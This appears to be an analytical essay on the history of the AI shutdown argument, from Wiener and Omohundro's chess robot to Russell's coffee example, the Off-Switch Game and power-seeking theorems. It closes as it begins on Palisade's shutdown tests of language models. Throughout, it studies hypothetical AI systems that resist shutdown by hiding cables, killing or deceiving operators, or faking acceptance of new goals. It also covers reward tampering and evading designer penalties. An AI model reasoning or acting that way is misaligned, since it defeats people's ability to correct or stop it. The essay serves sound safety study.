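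Wiener had most of what he needed to make the off-switch argument. In *God and Golem* he writes that a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to, and that a machine playing a war game for victory will pursue victory even if this means exterminating its own side. He did not go on to say that such a machine might also treat an order to stop as an obstacle to victory. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might get the upper hand. He said that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. If people turned out to be less smart than their machines, he said, "that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide."

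Later readers have nevertheless placed these writers in one tradition. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, cites Turing's remark about turning off the power and Good's ultraintelligent machine as early sources for the idea of artificial superintelligence. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes that parts of the 1960 article overlap strongly with the forum's own discussions of AI risk. The resemblance is real, but the passages the post picks out include the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice, where the trouble comes from what people asked for.

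## Omohundro's drive to self-preservation

Machines that protect themselves were common in science fiction, though Wiener, Samuel and Good did not describe one. In Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", the Third Law of Robotics requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the First Law, which forbids it to harm people or let them come to harm, or with the Second, which requires it to obey orders. The robot in the story is expensive, so its makers strengthened its Third Law. It ends up circling a pool of selenium because its self-protection exactly balances a casually worded order to fetch some.

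In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) tells a San Francisco audience that virtually any rational agent will work hard to preserve itself, "even if that is not directly built in to it". He imagines a programmer who writes a chess program and finds, to his annoyance, that it is trying to keep people from shutting it off. Asimov's robots, by contrast, protect themselves because their makers gave them a rule, which the makers can strengthen, weaken or leave out. That rule ranks below obedience, so a person can stop one of these robots by ordering it to switch itself off. The chess program's self-protection comes from its chess goal, so nothing ranks it below obedience, and the program will disregard an order to stop unless its goal gives the order some weight.

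### Yudkowsky's version of 2001

At least one writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had derived self-protection from other goals six years earlier. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) calls some subgoals "convergent", meaning that they turn up under many different final goals even if nobody designs them in. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and went on to co-write *Corrigibility*.

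Personal survival is one of his examples, though he reaches it indirectly. He argues that a typical goal-seeking system has a reason to want the future to contain something effective that shares its goal. Its own survival is one simple way to arrange this, but a newcomer from the star Aldebaran with the same goal would do equally well. He also gives exceptions. A machine whose goal is to terminate itself will not try to survive, and a machine with a "once-off" goal, which no later event can undo, has no use for its own existence after reaching it.

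Yudkowsky concludes that convergent subgoals are "not a killer problem", because a subgoal cannot override the goal it serves. If a machine's final goal takes account of people's welfare, it will not protect itself in ways that defeat that goal. Omohundro could agree. His chess robot is dangerous because its designers left people out of its goal. Yudkowsky also spoke at the 2007 meeting, but we can't tell from that whether Omohundro took the idea from him or worked it out for himself.

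### From circular preferences to expected utility

Omohundro wanted a conclusion that would hold for an AI of any design, so in a ten-minute talk in Memphis on 3 March 2008, he began with a system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Once it is powerful enough, such a system can change its own software or hardware. A better algorithm will help with the goal for as long as the system runs, so he expected nearly every powerful system to study itself and remove its flaws.

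The flaws that matter here are what he calls *vulnerabilities*, ways of using up space, time, matter or usable energy with no benefit by the system's own standards. In the San Francisco talk, his traveller with circular preferences prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose each drive costs her $10. She makes three drives, regards each as an improvement, and finishes where she started with $30 less. No utility function can describe her preferences, because it would have to satisfy

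*u*(Palo Alto) < *u*(San Francisco) < *u*(Berkeley) < *u*(Palo Alto),

and no number is smaller than itself.

Other vulnerabilities involve chance. Suppose a gambler thinks that each horse in a two-horse race has a 60 per cent chance of winning. He will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. If he buys both at that price, he pays $1.20 and collects $1, whichever horse wins.

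Omohundro's theorem is that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximiser. The full argument is in an earlier paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Von Neumann and his successors had derived the same behaviour from axioms of rational choice, but Omohundro saw no reason why an AI with a complicated history should obey them. He thought it more persuasive to show that an agent that breaks the axioms makes itself vulnerable.

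Animals suffer the same kind of loss, so Omohundro has to explain why machines would do better. He remembers a bird that attacked its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed the fault because the bird's ancestors had never encountered a shiny bumper. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to look for faults in situations it has not met, and to remove them if the repair doesn't take too many resources.

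An observer who sees only the driving can't tell the woman with circular preferences from one who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and visits her parents in Palo Alto. The second woman drives the same loop but wastes nothing, because she wants to be in different places at different times. The theorem also doesn't determine which of her three preferences the first woman should drop, and each choice leaves her with a different favourite city. So even if self-improvement turns a muddled system into a utility maximiser, it may be hard to predict what the system will maximise. Omohundro argues that we can still predict some of what it will do, because certain subgoals help with almost any utility function.

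### Protecting the utility function

Omohundro first discusses the subgoal of preserving the utility function in Memphis. He imagines an agent that loves books. If a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gave it the goal of burning books, it would work just as efficiently against everything it now values. The agent therefore has a strong reason to protect its utility function, for example by locking copies of it in safe places.

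He allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a machine must store its utility function physically. An agent might have the peculiar goal of keeping its stored utility function at zero for as long as possible. It might delete a part of the function that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. Or it might give itself a taste for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. Omohundro credits this last case to Carl Shulman and finds it the most interesting. Bostrom adds the case of an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

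The wording of the utility function also matters. A chess robot will probably contain a counter that records how many games it has won. If its utility is the number on the counter, it can do better by raising that number directly than by playing chess. Omohundro compares this to rats that refused food and pressed a lever to send current through wires in their pleasure centres. If the robot's utility is the number of games it actually wins, tampering with the counter does not increase its utility.

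### The chess robot

The argument about shutdown has the same form. Suppose a chess robot wins four games a day, and its utility is the number of games it wins from now on. An engineer plans to unplug it for good tonight, but it would otherwise run another 250 days. If the robot does nothing, it will win no more games. If it hides its power cable tonight, it will miss tomorrow's games but, if the plan works, win 4 × 249 = 996 games after that, so it hides the cable.

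If the engineer wants to unplug the robot for only a day, to fit a faster processor that will let it win five games a day, the robot has a reason to let him. It would win 5 × 249 = 1,245 games with the new processor and 1,000 without it. A robot may therefore resist a temporary power cut at a strategic moment, the kind Turing mentioned, much less than a permanent one.

Omohundro overstates his case when he says that an outcome in which an agent dies has the lowest possible utility for it. A robot that stays on and loses every game wins no more games than one that is switched off. If this robot expected to face unbeatable opponents for the next 250 days, it would gain nothing by hiding the cable.

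Omohundro expects a self-protecting system to take many ordinary precautions. Like a careful IT department, it would keep spare copies of its data in different places, harden itself physically and guard against intruders. It might also favour strong legal protection for property. In one example, a weak system scrambles its stored energy so that only it can unscramble the energy, which gives a stronger system a reason to trade with it instead of taking it over. Self-protection becomes a problem when the threat comes from the system's owner.

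### The roboticist who keeps trying

In a later version of the example, Omohundro imagines nervous onlookers asking about safety and a roboticist replying, "We can always unplug it!" He argues that if the robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will be motivated to stop him permanently. The chess utility function gives no negative weight to murder, so the robot "will become a killer".

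The robot can be more dangerous to a persistent roboticist than to one who gives up easily. Suppose it loses one game each time it blocks an attempt to switch it off, or 50 games if it stops the roboticist for good. If it expects ten attempts, it loses fewer games by blocking them. If it expects one a day for 250 days, blocking them all would lose 250 games, so stopping him permanently saves 200.

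Still, murder does not necessarily follow. The calculation favours whatever ends the attempts with the least effort and risk, which might be a second power supply or an argument that changes the roboticist's mind. A killing would also bring the police, who could unplug the robot themselves. Omohundro considers such pressures later in the article, suggesting that criminal systems might accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid imprisonment.

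Bill Hibbard (2014) illustrates the limits of deterrence in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* with a machine whose only instruction is to maximise a company's profits. It may avoid harmful acts because the legal consequences would lower profits, but it will commit them if it can find a way to evade those consequences. Similarly, the law restrains the chess robot only while the robot expects people to discover what it has done and be able to respond.

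### Shutdown and a change of goals

In his San Francisco talk, Omohundro puts protecting the utility function under the heading of avoiding death. The two drives lead to different behaviour, though readers often treat them as one. In his example, someone tries to alter the chess robot so that it also plays checkers. The robot isn't being switched off and may run for just as long, but it has a reason to resist the change because it would play less chess.

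A robot may even give up part of its goal to stay switched on. Suppose the engineer will unplug it unless it accepts a new goal that divides its time equally between chess and checkers. Accepting is better by the robot's present standards, because it would still win 500 games of chess, whereas it would win no more if unplugged. Omohundro expects defeated military systems to make this kind of bargain, and thinks a system short of money might let a marketer pay to modify its goals.

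In other cases an agent would do better to accept shutdown. If someone switches off the book-loving agent, it can do nothing more for books, but if the arsonist succeeds in changing its goals, it will burn them. Shutdown is better by the agent's present goals, so it has a reason to help anyone who offers to switch it off before that happens.

The difference also matters to people who want to correct a machine instead of stopping it. A chess robot that tolerated its off switch might still resist a change to its goal. A robot threatened with shutdown might also learn to appear to accept new goals, since that could keep it running and preserve its goal of playing chess.

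### What Omohundro means by a drive

In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His 2013 article defines them as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Under the first definition, counteracting a drive removes it, whereas under the second, the tendency may remain even though the system doesn't act on it. The San Francisco talk fits the second definition better, because Omohundro says there that an agent's top-level goals can overrule a drive, but "there is an economic cost" when they do.

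Suppose the designer gives the chess robot a penalty equal to 2,000 lost games if it resists the engineer. Hiding the cable is now worth 996 − 2,000 = −1,004, compared with zero for doing nothing, so the robot leaves the cable alone. But the robot still misses 1,000 games if it is unplugged. If it can find a way to keep playing that the designer did not think to count as resistance, the robot has as much reason as before to use that method.

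Omohundro sees the same difficulty in stopping a machine from improving itself. If programmers block its access to its own code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they make the thought of changing its code nauseating, it might build another machine to do the work, or add a new layer of software that it can change without touching the existing code.

Bostrom and Hibbard both object to the word "drive". Bostrom grants that it is short and evocative, but thinks it suggests a felt pull that willpower may sometimes resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though people with very different aims do it to avoid trouble. The comparison suits the chess robot, which hides its cable because of what would happen otherwise.

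Hibbard rejects both "drives" and "instrumental goals", and argues that what they describe should be called actions. He is clearly right about the simplest kind of utility maximiser. The chess robot has a utility function, some forecasts and a list of possible actions, of which it ranks hiding the cable highest. Its code contains no survival drive or survival goal. But the word "action" makes it harder to say what hiding a cable, making a copy and misleading an engineer have in common. A robot that plans by breaking a large task into smaller ones might also have "stay plugged in" as an explicit subgoal. "Instrumental goal" seems the best of the three terms, provided that readers don't assume it names a separate part of the machine.

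### The charge of anthropomorphism

Omohundro's vocabulary makes it easier to accuse him of treating machines like people. He even asks us to see the matter "from the chess robot's point of view". Yudkowsky had already noticed that speculation about what machines might come to want often settles on personal survival, an instinct people have and fear in one another. The idea that machines would try to preserve themselves may therefore seem more plausible than the argument for it justifies.

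Yudkowsky's account shows that the argument does not depend on the resemblance. He regards selfishness as something evolution added to animals, and imagines that a young AI, asked about its welfare, would reply, "The welfare of *what*?" He makes the same point about retaliation. A person who is punched has an instinct to hit back, but a machine would have to work out whether hitting back served its goals. He also doubts that the machine would turn its conclusion into an instinct, because a fast computer can redo the calculation in almost no time and an instinct would sometimes fire when hitting back did harm. If the same holds for survival, the chess robot has no reason to acquire a fear of death, and such a fear might keep it from accepting the new processor.

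Omohundro can also say that he took his model from economics rather than from people. He considers the rational agent of economics a poor description of human beings, but expects it to fit AI systems much better. Some of the listeners who shouted at him objected to this step, and he recalls them screaming that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". He replies that the logic is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to his friends. That is a fair defence of the point about the off switch, but it doesn't show that AI systems will come to behave like rational economic agents.

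### Bostrom's restatement

Bostrom's 2012 version does not need that prediction. Bostrom assumes only that an agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists later, it can often act to make the goal more likely, so it has an instrumental reason to try to survive. The more intelligent the agent, the more likely it is to recognise such reasons. He does not mention circular preferences or machines that rewrite themselves here.

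Bostrom also makes a weaker claim than Omohundro. Omohundro had said in San Francisco that an agent would do "almost anything it can" to avoid dying. Bostrom says that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that place no final value on their own survival would still care about it instrumentally "to some degree".

A program that can copy itself exactly, or move easily from one computer to another, may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. Bostrom therefore thinks that keeping the same final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. He says people tend to think the opposite because survival is usually one of their final goals.

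If the chess robot has an identical twin in another building that can take over its games, it may let the engineer unplug it without a struggle. But to stop the chess, the engineer has to unplug both robots, and they have the same reason to prevent that as a single robot would.

### Do real systems become utility maximisers?

Omohundro told his audience in Memphis that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on the design he described, including all those discussed at the conference. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog article from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, rejects this claim. It argues that a chess program has no goals of its own, because people choose both the goal and the set of options that the program searches. According to the article, the goal has no meaning outside that set, so more computing power could never lead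 the program to seize resources or threaten its opponent.

The objection holds for an ordinary chess program. Such a program can only choose among legal moves, which don't include hiding a cable or rewriting its own code. Since it can't choose to improve itself, the pressure towards rational behaviour doesn't apply to it. Omohundro's robot has a much wider choice of actions from the beginning, and he doesn't explain how a program limited to legal moves would become such a robot.

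Responsible Intelligent Systems considers the reply that a program might have wider options, but dismisses it as begging the question. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, the article says, nobody should be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. This concedes most of what Omohundro needs, since he was warning designers what to expect from a chess player that can act in the world, and it leaves the two sides differing mainly over whether anyone will build one.

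Hibbard gives a reason to think that people will build systems with a wide range of options, though not for chess. He contrasts a self-driving car with an imaginary company's AI. Engineers designed most of the car's model of its surroundings, which consists of roads, signs and other traffic and can't represent any action that would manipulate or threaten humanity. The company's AI talks to all the company's customers and learns a detailed model of how they influence one another. The company wants that model because it helps sell things, but the model would also include the people who might switch the AI off.

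Even a machine with a wide range of options might never become a perfect utility maximiser. Omohundro accepts that a system will leave some inconsistencies in place if removing them takes too much effort. His 2013 article describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. He thus claims that these systems will develop towards full rationality, but not that they will reach it.

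These doubts weaken Omohundro's claim about AI of every design more than his point about the off switch. A chess robot with circular preferences about openings may waste time switching between them, but it could still work out that it will win no games while unplugged. It would have a reason to resist being unplugged as long as it could foresee this, cared about future games and had some way to prevent the shutdown.

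## The argument that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead

Many people know the off-switch argument from Stuart Russell's joke, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) told a TED audience that this was the one thing to remember from his talk and that they should repeat it three times a day. In his example, a robot whose only instruction is to fetch the coffee works out how it might fail, finds that someone might switch it off, and disables the switch. Russell's argument, unlike Omohundro's, does not require the robot to rewrite itself first.

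### When Russell first used the line

Russell had made the same point without the coffee example by November 2014. That month the website Edge published Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the fear that machines will take over to a religious belief. Russell wrote in a comment that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to ensure its own continued existence, because surviving helps it succeed in its assigned task. He complained that other contributors had ignored Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility* two months later.

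The coffee example appears in two of Russell's works from mid-2016. His article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, in the June issue of Scientific American, says that a machine cannot achieve its purpose "if it is dead", and the next sentence gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The slides for his talk *AI: The Story So Far* include the line "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead." The slides are undated, but the Future of Humanity Institute lists the talk as the opening keynote of a colloquium series, which began on 27 May 2016 according to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. A June magazine could have reached readers before then, so these dates don't show which version came first.

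The familiar wording seems to have appeared slightly later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it in *The Off-Switch Game*, which they released in November 2016 and later revised. They credit it to the Scientific American article, which doesn't contain that exact sentence. Russell (2017) put it on a slide for a workshop that January, just after Turing's remark about turning off the power.

The slogan therefore appeared more than a year after the formal paper on shutdown and eight years after *The Basic AI Drives*. Readers can easily reverse this order because *The Off-Switch Game* quotes the coffee line before introducing the shutdown problem, which can give the impression that Soares and colleagues set out to formalise the line. An earlier talk containing the line may turn up, but it would change the order only if it dated from before January 2015.

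### Five premises and some arithmetic

The joke leaves out most of the argument. To get from the coffee to a robot that resists its off switch, we need five premises:

1. The robot chooses its actions by their expected effect on a goal.
2. Being off makes the goal less likely.
3. The robot understands the switch and can affect it.
4. Resisting costs less than it gains.
5. Nothing in the goal counts against resisting.

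Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and anything else is worth 0. There is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch it off before it gets back. If nobody does, it has a 0.95 chance of delivering the coffee, because it sometimes trips. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 0.02 but removes the risk of being switched off, so it is worth 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. The robot disables the switch because that option is worth more.

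This assumes that resisting always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability *q*, and that if it fails, someone notices and stops the robot for good. Resisting is then worth 0.95*q* − 0.02, which is more than the 0.855 from leaving the switch alone only when *q* is above about 0.92, so even a robot with a 90% chance of success should not resist.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *s* the chance of success when nobody interferes, and *c* the cost of resisting, the attempt pays when

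*q* > 1 − *p* + *c*/*s*.

The more likely a shutdown is, the worse the odds of success the robot should accept. If it is 90 per cent sure that someone is about to switch it off, it has little to lose, and an attempt is worthwhile whenever *q* is above about 0.12. An owner who announces a shutdown well in advance may therefore give the robot a reason to make an attempt it would not otherwise have risked.

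*Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a stronger claim that Russell made in an online debate with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. Russell describes a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions to move between states and collect rewards. The only reward is for fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the agent will necessarily press the button, even without hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

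He is right about a model in which the button always works and pressing it carries no penalty. Pressing it then gains 0.95*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is. But if pressing carries a penalty of 0.02, as in the example above, the robot should press only when *p* is above about 0.021. "However small" therefore holds only without a penalty, and in a real coffee shop there probably would be one, since even a short delay counts against pressing if the agent prefers to deliver sooner.

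The downsides also limit how far the robot should go. In Scientific American, it has an incentive to disable its switch "or even" exterminate anyone who might interfere, and at TED it tasers the other customers in Starbucks. Suppose disabling the switch leaves a 0.01 chance that somebody will stop the robot in another way. Tasering everyone can then add at most 0.0095 to the value of the errand, so it is worthwhile only if the delay, spilled coffee and angry customers reduce that value by less. The argument therefore supports disabling the switch much more strongly than it supports tasering the customers.

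### Machines that don't look ahead

Omohundro's definition of AI includes the premise about choosing actions, so the premise is true of every sophisticated machine he would call an AI. We still have to find out which machines meet that definition.

A robot could fetch coffee by following a painted line to the counter and back, stopping whenever something blocked its way. Such a robot never compares a future in which it is on with one in which it is off, so the fact that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead doesn't affect what it does. Many real machines combine planning with fixed rules. A delivery robot might plan its route and follow fixed rules for everything else, in which case the planning part can't choose to do anything about the switch.

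A machine may also look ahead only a short way. Suppose the errand takes ten minutes and the robot considers only the next minute. Disabling the switch takes effort now, and the coffee would arrive after that minute is over. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, but it also has no reason to fetch the coffee.

A less extreme design shrinks the value of a reward for every minute of delay. If each minute multiplies it by 0.8, a coffee ten minutes away is worth about 0.11 of an immediate one. The gain from disabling the switch falls from 0.095 to about 0.01, less than the 0.02 the robot loses by disabling it, so the robot leaves the switch alone. It would disable the switch only if the factor were above about 0.86 per minute. But a factor of 0.8 also reduces the value of the whole errand to about 0.09, so the robot won't set out if the walk would reduce its reward by more than that. Designers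 of a machine for long projects will want it to give weight to distant results, which also gives it more incentive to avoid a shutdown along the way.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) responds to some critics' claim that we can't predict anything about machines much cleverer than we are, including whether they would resist being switched off. It gives the example of a chess program with enormous computing power. We can't predict the program's next move, because it plays so much better than we do, but for the same reason we can be very confident that it will win. This is a good reply if the machine is pursuing a goal, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular machine is doing so.

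### When being off does no harm to the goal

LeCun had earlier objected that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with him for this view. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who like Russell commented on Lanier's essay, argued that intelligence is the ability to find the means to a goal, which is different from wanting something, so a clever machine need not want to depose its masters. He thought people who feared this were projecting the psychology of dominant males onto machines.

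The coffee line is Russell's answer. On the 2016 slides it comes directly after the suggestion that we shouldn't put in "human" goals like self-preservation, and he introduces it by remarking that death isn't bad "per se". He can accept everything Pinker says about intelligence and goals, because the robot gets its goal from the person who wants coffee and uses its intelligence only to find the means, one of which is staying on. Pinker's objection works against stories in which machines turn power-hungry by themselves, but Russell rejects those too. In Scientific American he calls Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machine consciousness "just silly".

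One better reason to doubt that being off always harms the goal is that the job may be nearly done. Suppose the robot is a few steps from the table, and the chance that someone will switch it off before it arrives has fallen to 0.01. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, which is more than 0.93. LeCun pointed out in the debate with Russell that the robot has no more reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee. This is true if the goal is to deliver one cup, but not if the goal is to keep the office supplied with coffee.

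Even after fetching a single cup of coffee, a robot may not be certain it has done the job. If it is 99.9 per cent sure it brought the right coffee, staying on to check can gain it at most 0.001, so it has no reason to disable its off switch when doing so would lose it 0.02. If disabling the switch lost it nothing, even that small doubt would be reason enough to do it. The idea that a machine is harmless once it has finished its job therefore depends on resistance having a downside for the machine, as well as on the job having an end.

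The robot may also have a replacement that would succeed with probability *v*. Resisting then gains only 0.1 × (0.95 − *v*), which is less than 0.02 once *v* is above 0.75. The replacement can therefore be considerably less reliable than the original and still remove the reason to resist. As with the chess robot's twin, this fails if the owner no longer wants coffee and intends to stop both robots.

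The remaining case is a machine that treats the switch as evidence that it has made a mistake. Suppose its goal is to do what is good for its owner, and that there is no risk of tripping. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 to her nine times in ten. The other time, there is a toddler in the way that the robot can't see, and carrying on is worth −2. If she switches the robot off exactly when the toddler is there, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9. Disabling it is worth 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the robot should leave it alone.

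Now suppose that nobody is watching, and a faulty fuse cuts the power at random one time in ten. Leaving the fuse alone is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and bypassing it is worth 0.68. The chance of being stopped is the same as before, but the robot now has a reason to resist, because the fuse's failures are unrelated to the toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same contrast between a person at the switch and a random bolt of lightning. The usual coffee story treats shutdown by a person as if it were also random.

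Russell's proposed remedy, which makes the machine uncertain about what people want, starts from this case. Whether it works depends partly on the person. *The Off-Switch Game* and the later *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) both find that a machine has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is very sure what the person wants and expects that person to choose badly. An owner who presses the switch at random gives the machine no more reason to allow a shutdown than the fuse does.

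The case also depends on the robot's goal. A robot that cares only about delivering coffee may understand that its owner pressed the switch because of the toddler. It learns something about the toddler and the owner from this, but delivering the coffee is worth no less by its own standard.

### Whether the machine can do anything about the switch

IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will have thought of that too. This answers only part of the claim, because a machine may think of the switch and still have no way to affect it.

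Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced AI system may be no easier than winning at Go against AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But AlphaGo, like Samuel's checkers program, could choose only among legal moves, so it could not affect its power supply. The comparison holds only if the machine has some influence over its power supply, over copies of itself on other computers, or over the people who might turn it off.

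The people are the hardest to put out of the machine's reach. An engineer can lock the circuit breaker in another room, but a machine that gives useful advice has to talk to someone, and that person may have the key. Russell mentions researchers who would seal machines inside a kind of firewall, where they could answer questions but never act on the world. He objects that we have yet to invent a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, and that sealing the machines in would mean giving up on superintelligent robots. This is a strong objection to claims of perfect security, but a weaker barrier can still help by lowering the chance that an attempt will work. In the coffee example, any chance below 0.92 is low enough.

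In his TED talk, Russell said the coffee argument is exactly the plot of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The computer HAL has a mission that conflicts with the crew's objectives. HAL knows he can be switched off and resists, but loses because Dave outwits him, and Russell warned that "we might not be so lucky."

The robot's choice depends on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. If its owner secretly plans a shutdown, that estimate stays low and the robot has little reason to prepare. This isn't a very stable form of safety, since the robot would have a reason to find out her plans if doing so took little effort.

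### Safeguards in the goal

LeCun replied that the toy model mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them such objectives with no safeguards. He was attacking the premise that nothing in the robot's goal counts against resisting shutdown. In the coffee example, a small safeguard is enough to change the robot's choice. If the designer subtracts 0.08 whenever the robot disables its switch, disabling it is worth 0.85, slightly less than leaving it alone.

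The penalty has to be larger if the robot thinks a shutdown is more likely. If it is certain that someone will switch it off, leaving the switch alone is worth 0 and disabling it is worth 0.93, so a penalty of 0.08 is far too small. A designer who doesn't know what probability the robot will assign to a shutdown should set the penalty above 0.93. Even then, the penalty covers only the kinds of resistance the designer thought to describe, a weakness the chess robot shared.

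LeCun was predicting what engineers would do, while Russell was describing what follows if they give a machine a fixed objective and nothing else, so both could be right. Their actual disagreement is about how hard it is to write a safeguard that works, which the toy model can't settle because it contains no safeguards.

Chris Anderson, the host at TED, asked Russell about hard-wiring a machine to comply whenever any human tries to switch it off, as a safeguard. Russell called this "a terrible idea" and gave the example of a self-driving car with a five-year-old inside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same example with a toddler, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

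This is a good objection to the words "any human ever", but it is less convincing against a rule that the car must stop safely when a parent or the operator tells it to. Lifts and trains already separate passengers from the people who can shut them down. The example of the child in the car doesn't address the remaining difficulty of making sure that a capable machine doesn't interfere with the people who have that authority.

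In his slides, Russell also responds to two other suggestions. The first is to build AI systems without explicit goals, to which he replies that we need "to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel". Later in the talk he asks how to stop a robot from disabling its switch and answers, "robot isn't given an objective!" Under his three principles, the robot does have an objective, to realise human values, but doesn't know at first what those values are, so this answer is consistent with his earlier reply despite its wording. The second suggestion is that humans and AI systems will work in teams, to which he replies that teamwork is impossible if their values conflict.

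### From coffee to almost any goal

Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that self-preservation would help with a very wide range of goals, not just fetching coffee, and a few writers have tried to prove similar claims.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it has put in a region determine which actions it can take there, and some actions produce more resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows a feasible plan that maximizes that sum.

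Suppose the agent wants to deliver coffee in a café and is indifferent to the garden next door, meaning that every state of the garden has the same utility. The garden has room for a solar panel that would take some energy to install and later replace that energy. They call such a plan a *cheap lunch*, because it returns the resources it uses and yields new ones. They prove that if the agent was going to leave the garden alone, and has enough spare resources for the cheap lunch, it can add the solar panel to its plan and do at least as well in the café.

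"At least as well" is a weak result because it also allows the agent to ignore the garden. They also argue that extra resources have positive value when the best plan includes an action that requires them. If the coffee machine needs more electricity than the café has, the agent has a reason to build in the garden. They conclude that agents will tend to seize resources unless something in their utility functions counts against it, and will trade with others only while trade gains them more than force would.

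Their proof is about resources, not off switches. In their model nobody can stop the agent, which continues until it chooses a special action called HALT. It seems fair to extend the model to shutdown by treating the agent's power supply as a resource, since they count anything that makes more actions possible as a resource.

They also assume that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and finds the best feasible plan, and that the regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. They admit that independent regions are not entirely realistic, and that it would be better to model the agent as part of its environment. They say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments obvious. The model is useful because it shows what a critic has to deny. For example, someone who expects a powerful machine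 to ignore us because it doesn't care about us has to explain why it would have no use for the things in our part of the world.

Alexander Turner and colleagues address the off switch more directly in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They hold the environment fixed and ask what share of all possible goals would favour a given choice. Suppose a robot can end up in the kitchen, in the office, in the garden or switched off. If it accepts shutdown now, it can only end up switched off. If four different rewards are assigned to these endings at random, "off" gets the largest one time in four, so in the other three cases the best policy is to stay on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Avoiding shutdown is one of their examples.

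"Most" here means most of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, which is not the same as most of the goals that people would give a machine. The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the endings. If being off in the kitchen, off in the office and off in the garden count as separate endings with separate rewards, the machine can end up off in as many ways as it can end up on, and the simple count no longer favours staying on. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and it doesn't show that a system trained by some particular method will end up with one.

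Gallow also chooses an agent's desires at random, but gets more limited results. He finds that rational choice is then biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping the same desires, and towards options that give the agent more choices later. He does not find a bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe.

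Gallow's conclusions and those of Turner's group are closer than they appear. Shutdown usually takes away later choices, so a bias towards having more choices can favour staying on even without a general bias towards survival. But a bias only makes one choice somewhat more likely than another, which is much weaker than the claim that a machine with almost any goal would resist shutdown.

The goals people choose for machines may be more relevant here than random goals. People pay for machines because they expect the machines' work to bring about something they want. There would be little point in building a machine if its goal would be achieved just as well with the machine switched off. This is a more practical reason to expect that being off will usually harm the goals people choose, at least until the job is done, and it doesn't require counting all possible goals. It leaves open whether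 resisting shutdown would do the goal more good than harm.

### Tests on language models

In 2025 researchers began reporting tests of whether language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, accept shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer it was using would shut down before it had finished the problems. In some versions of the test, Palisade also instructed the model to allow the shutdown.

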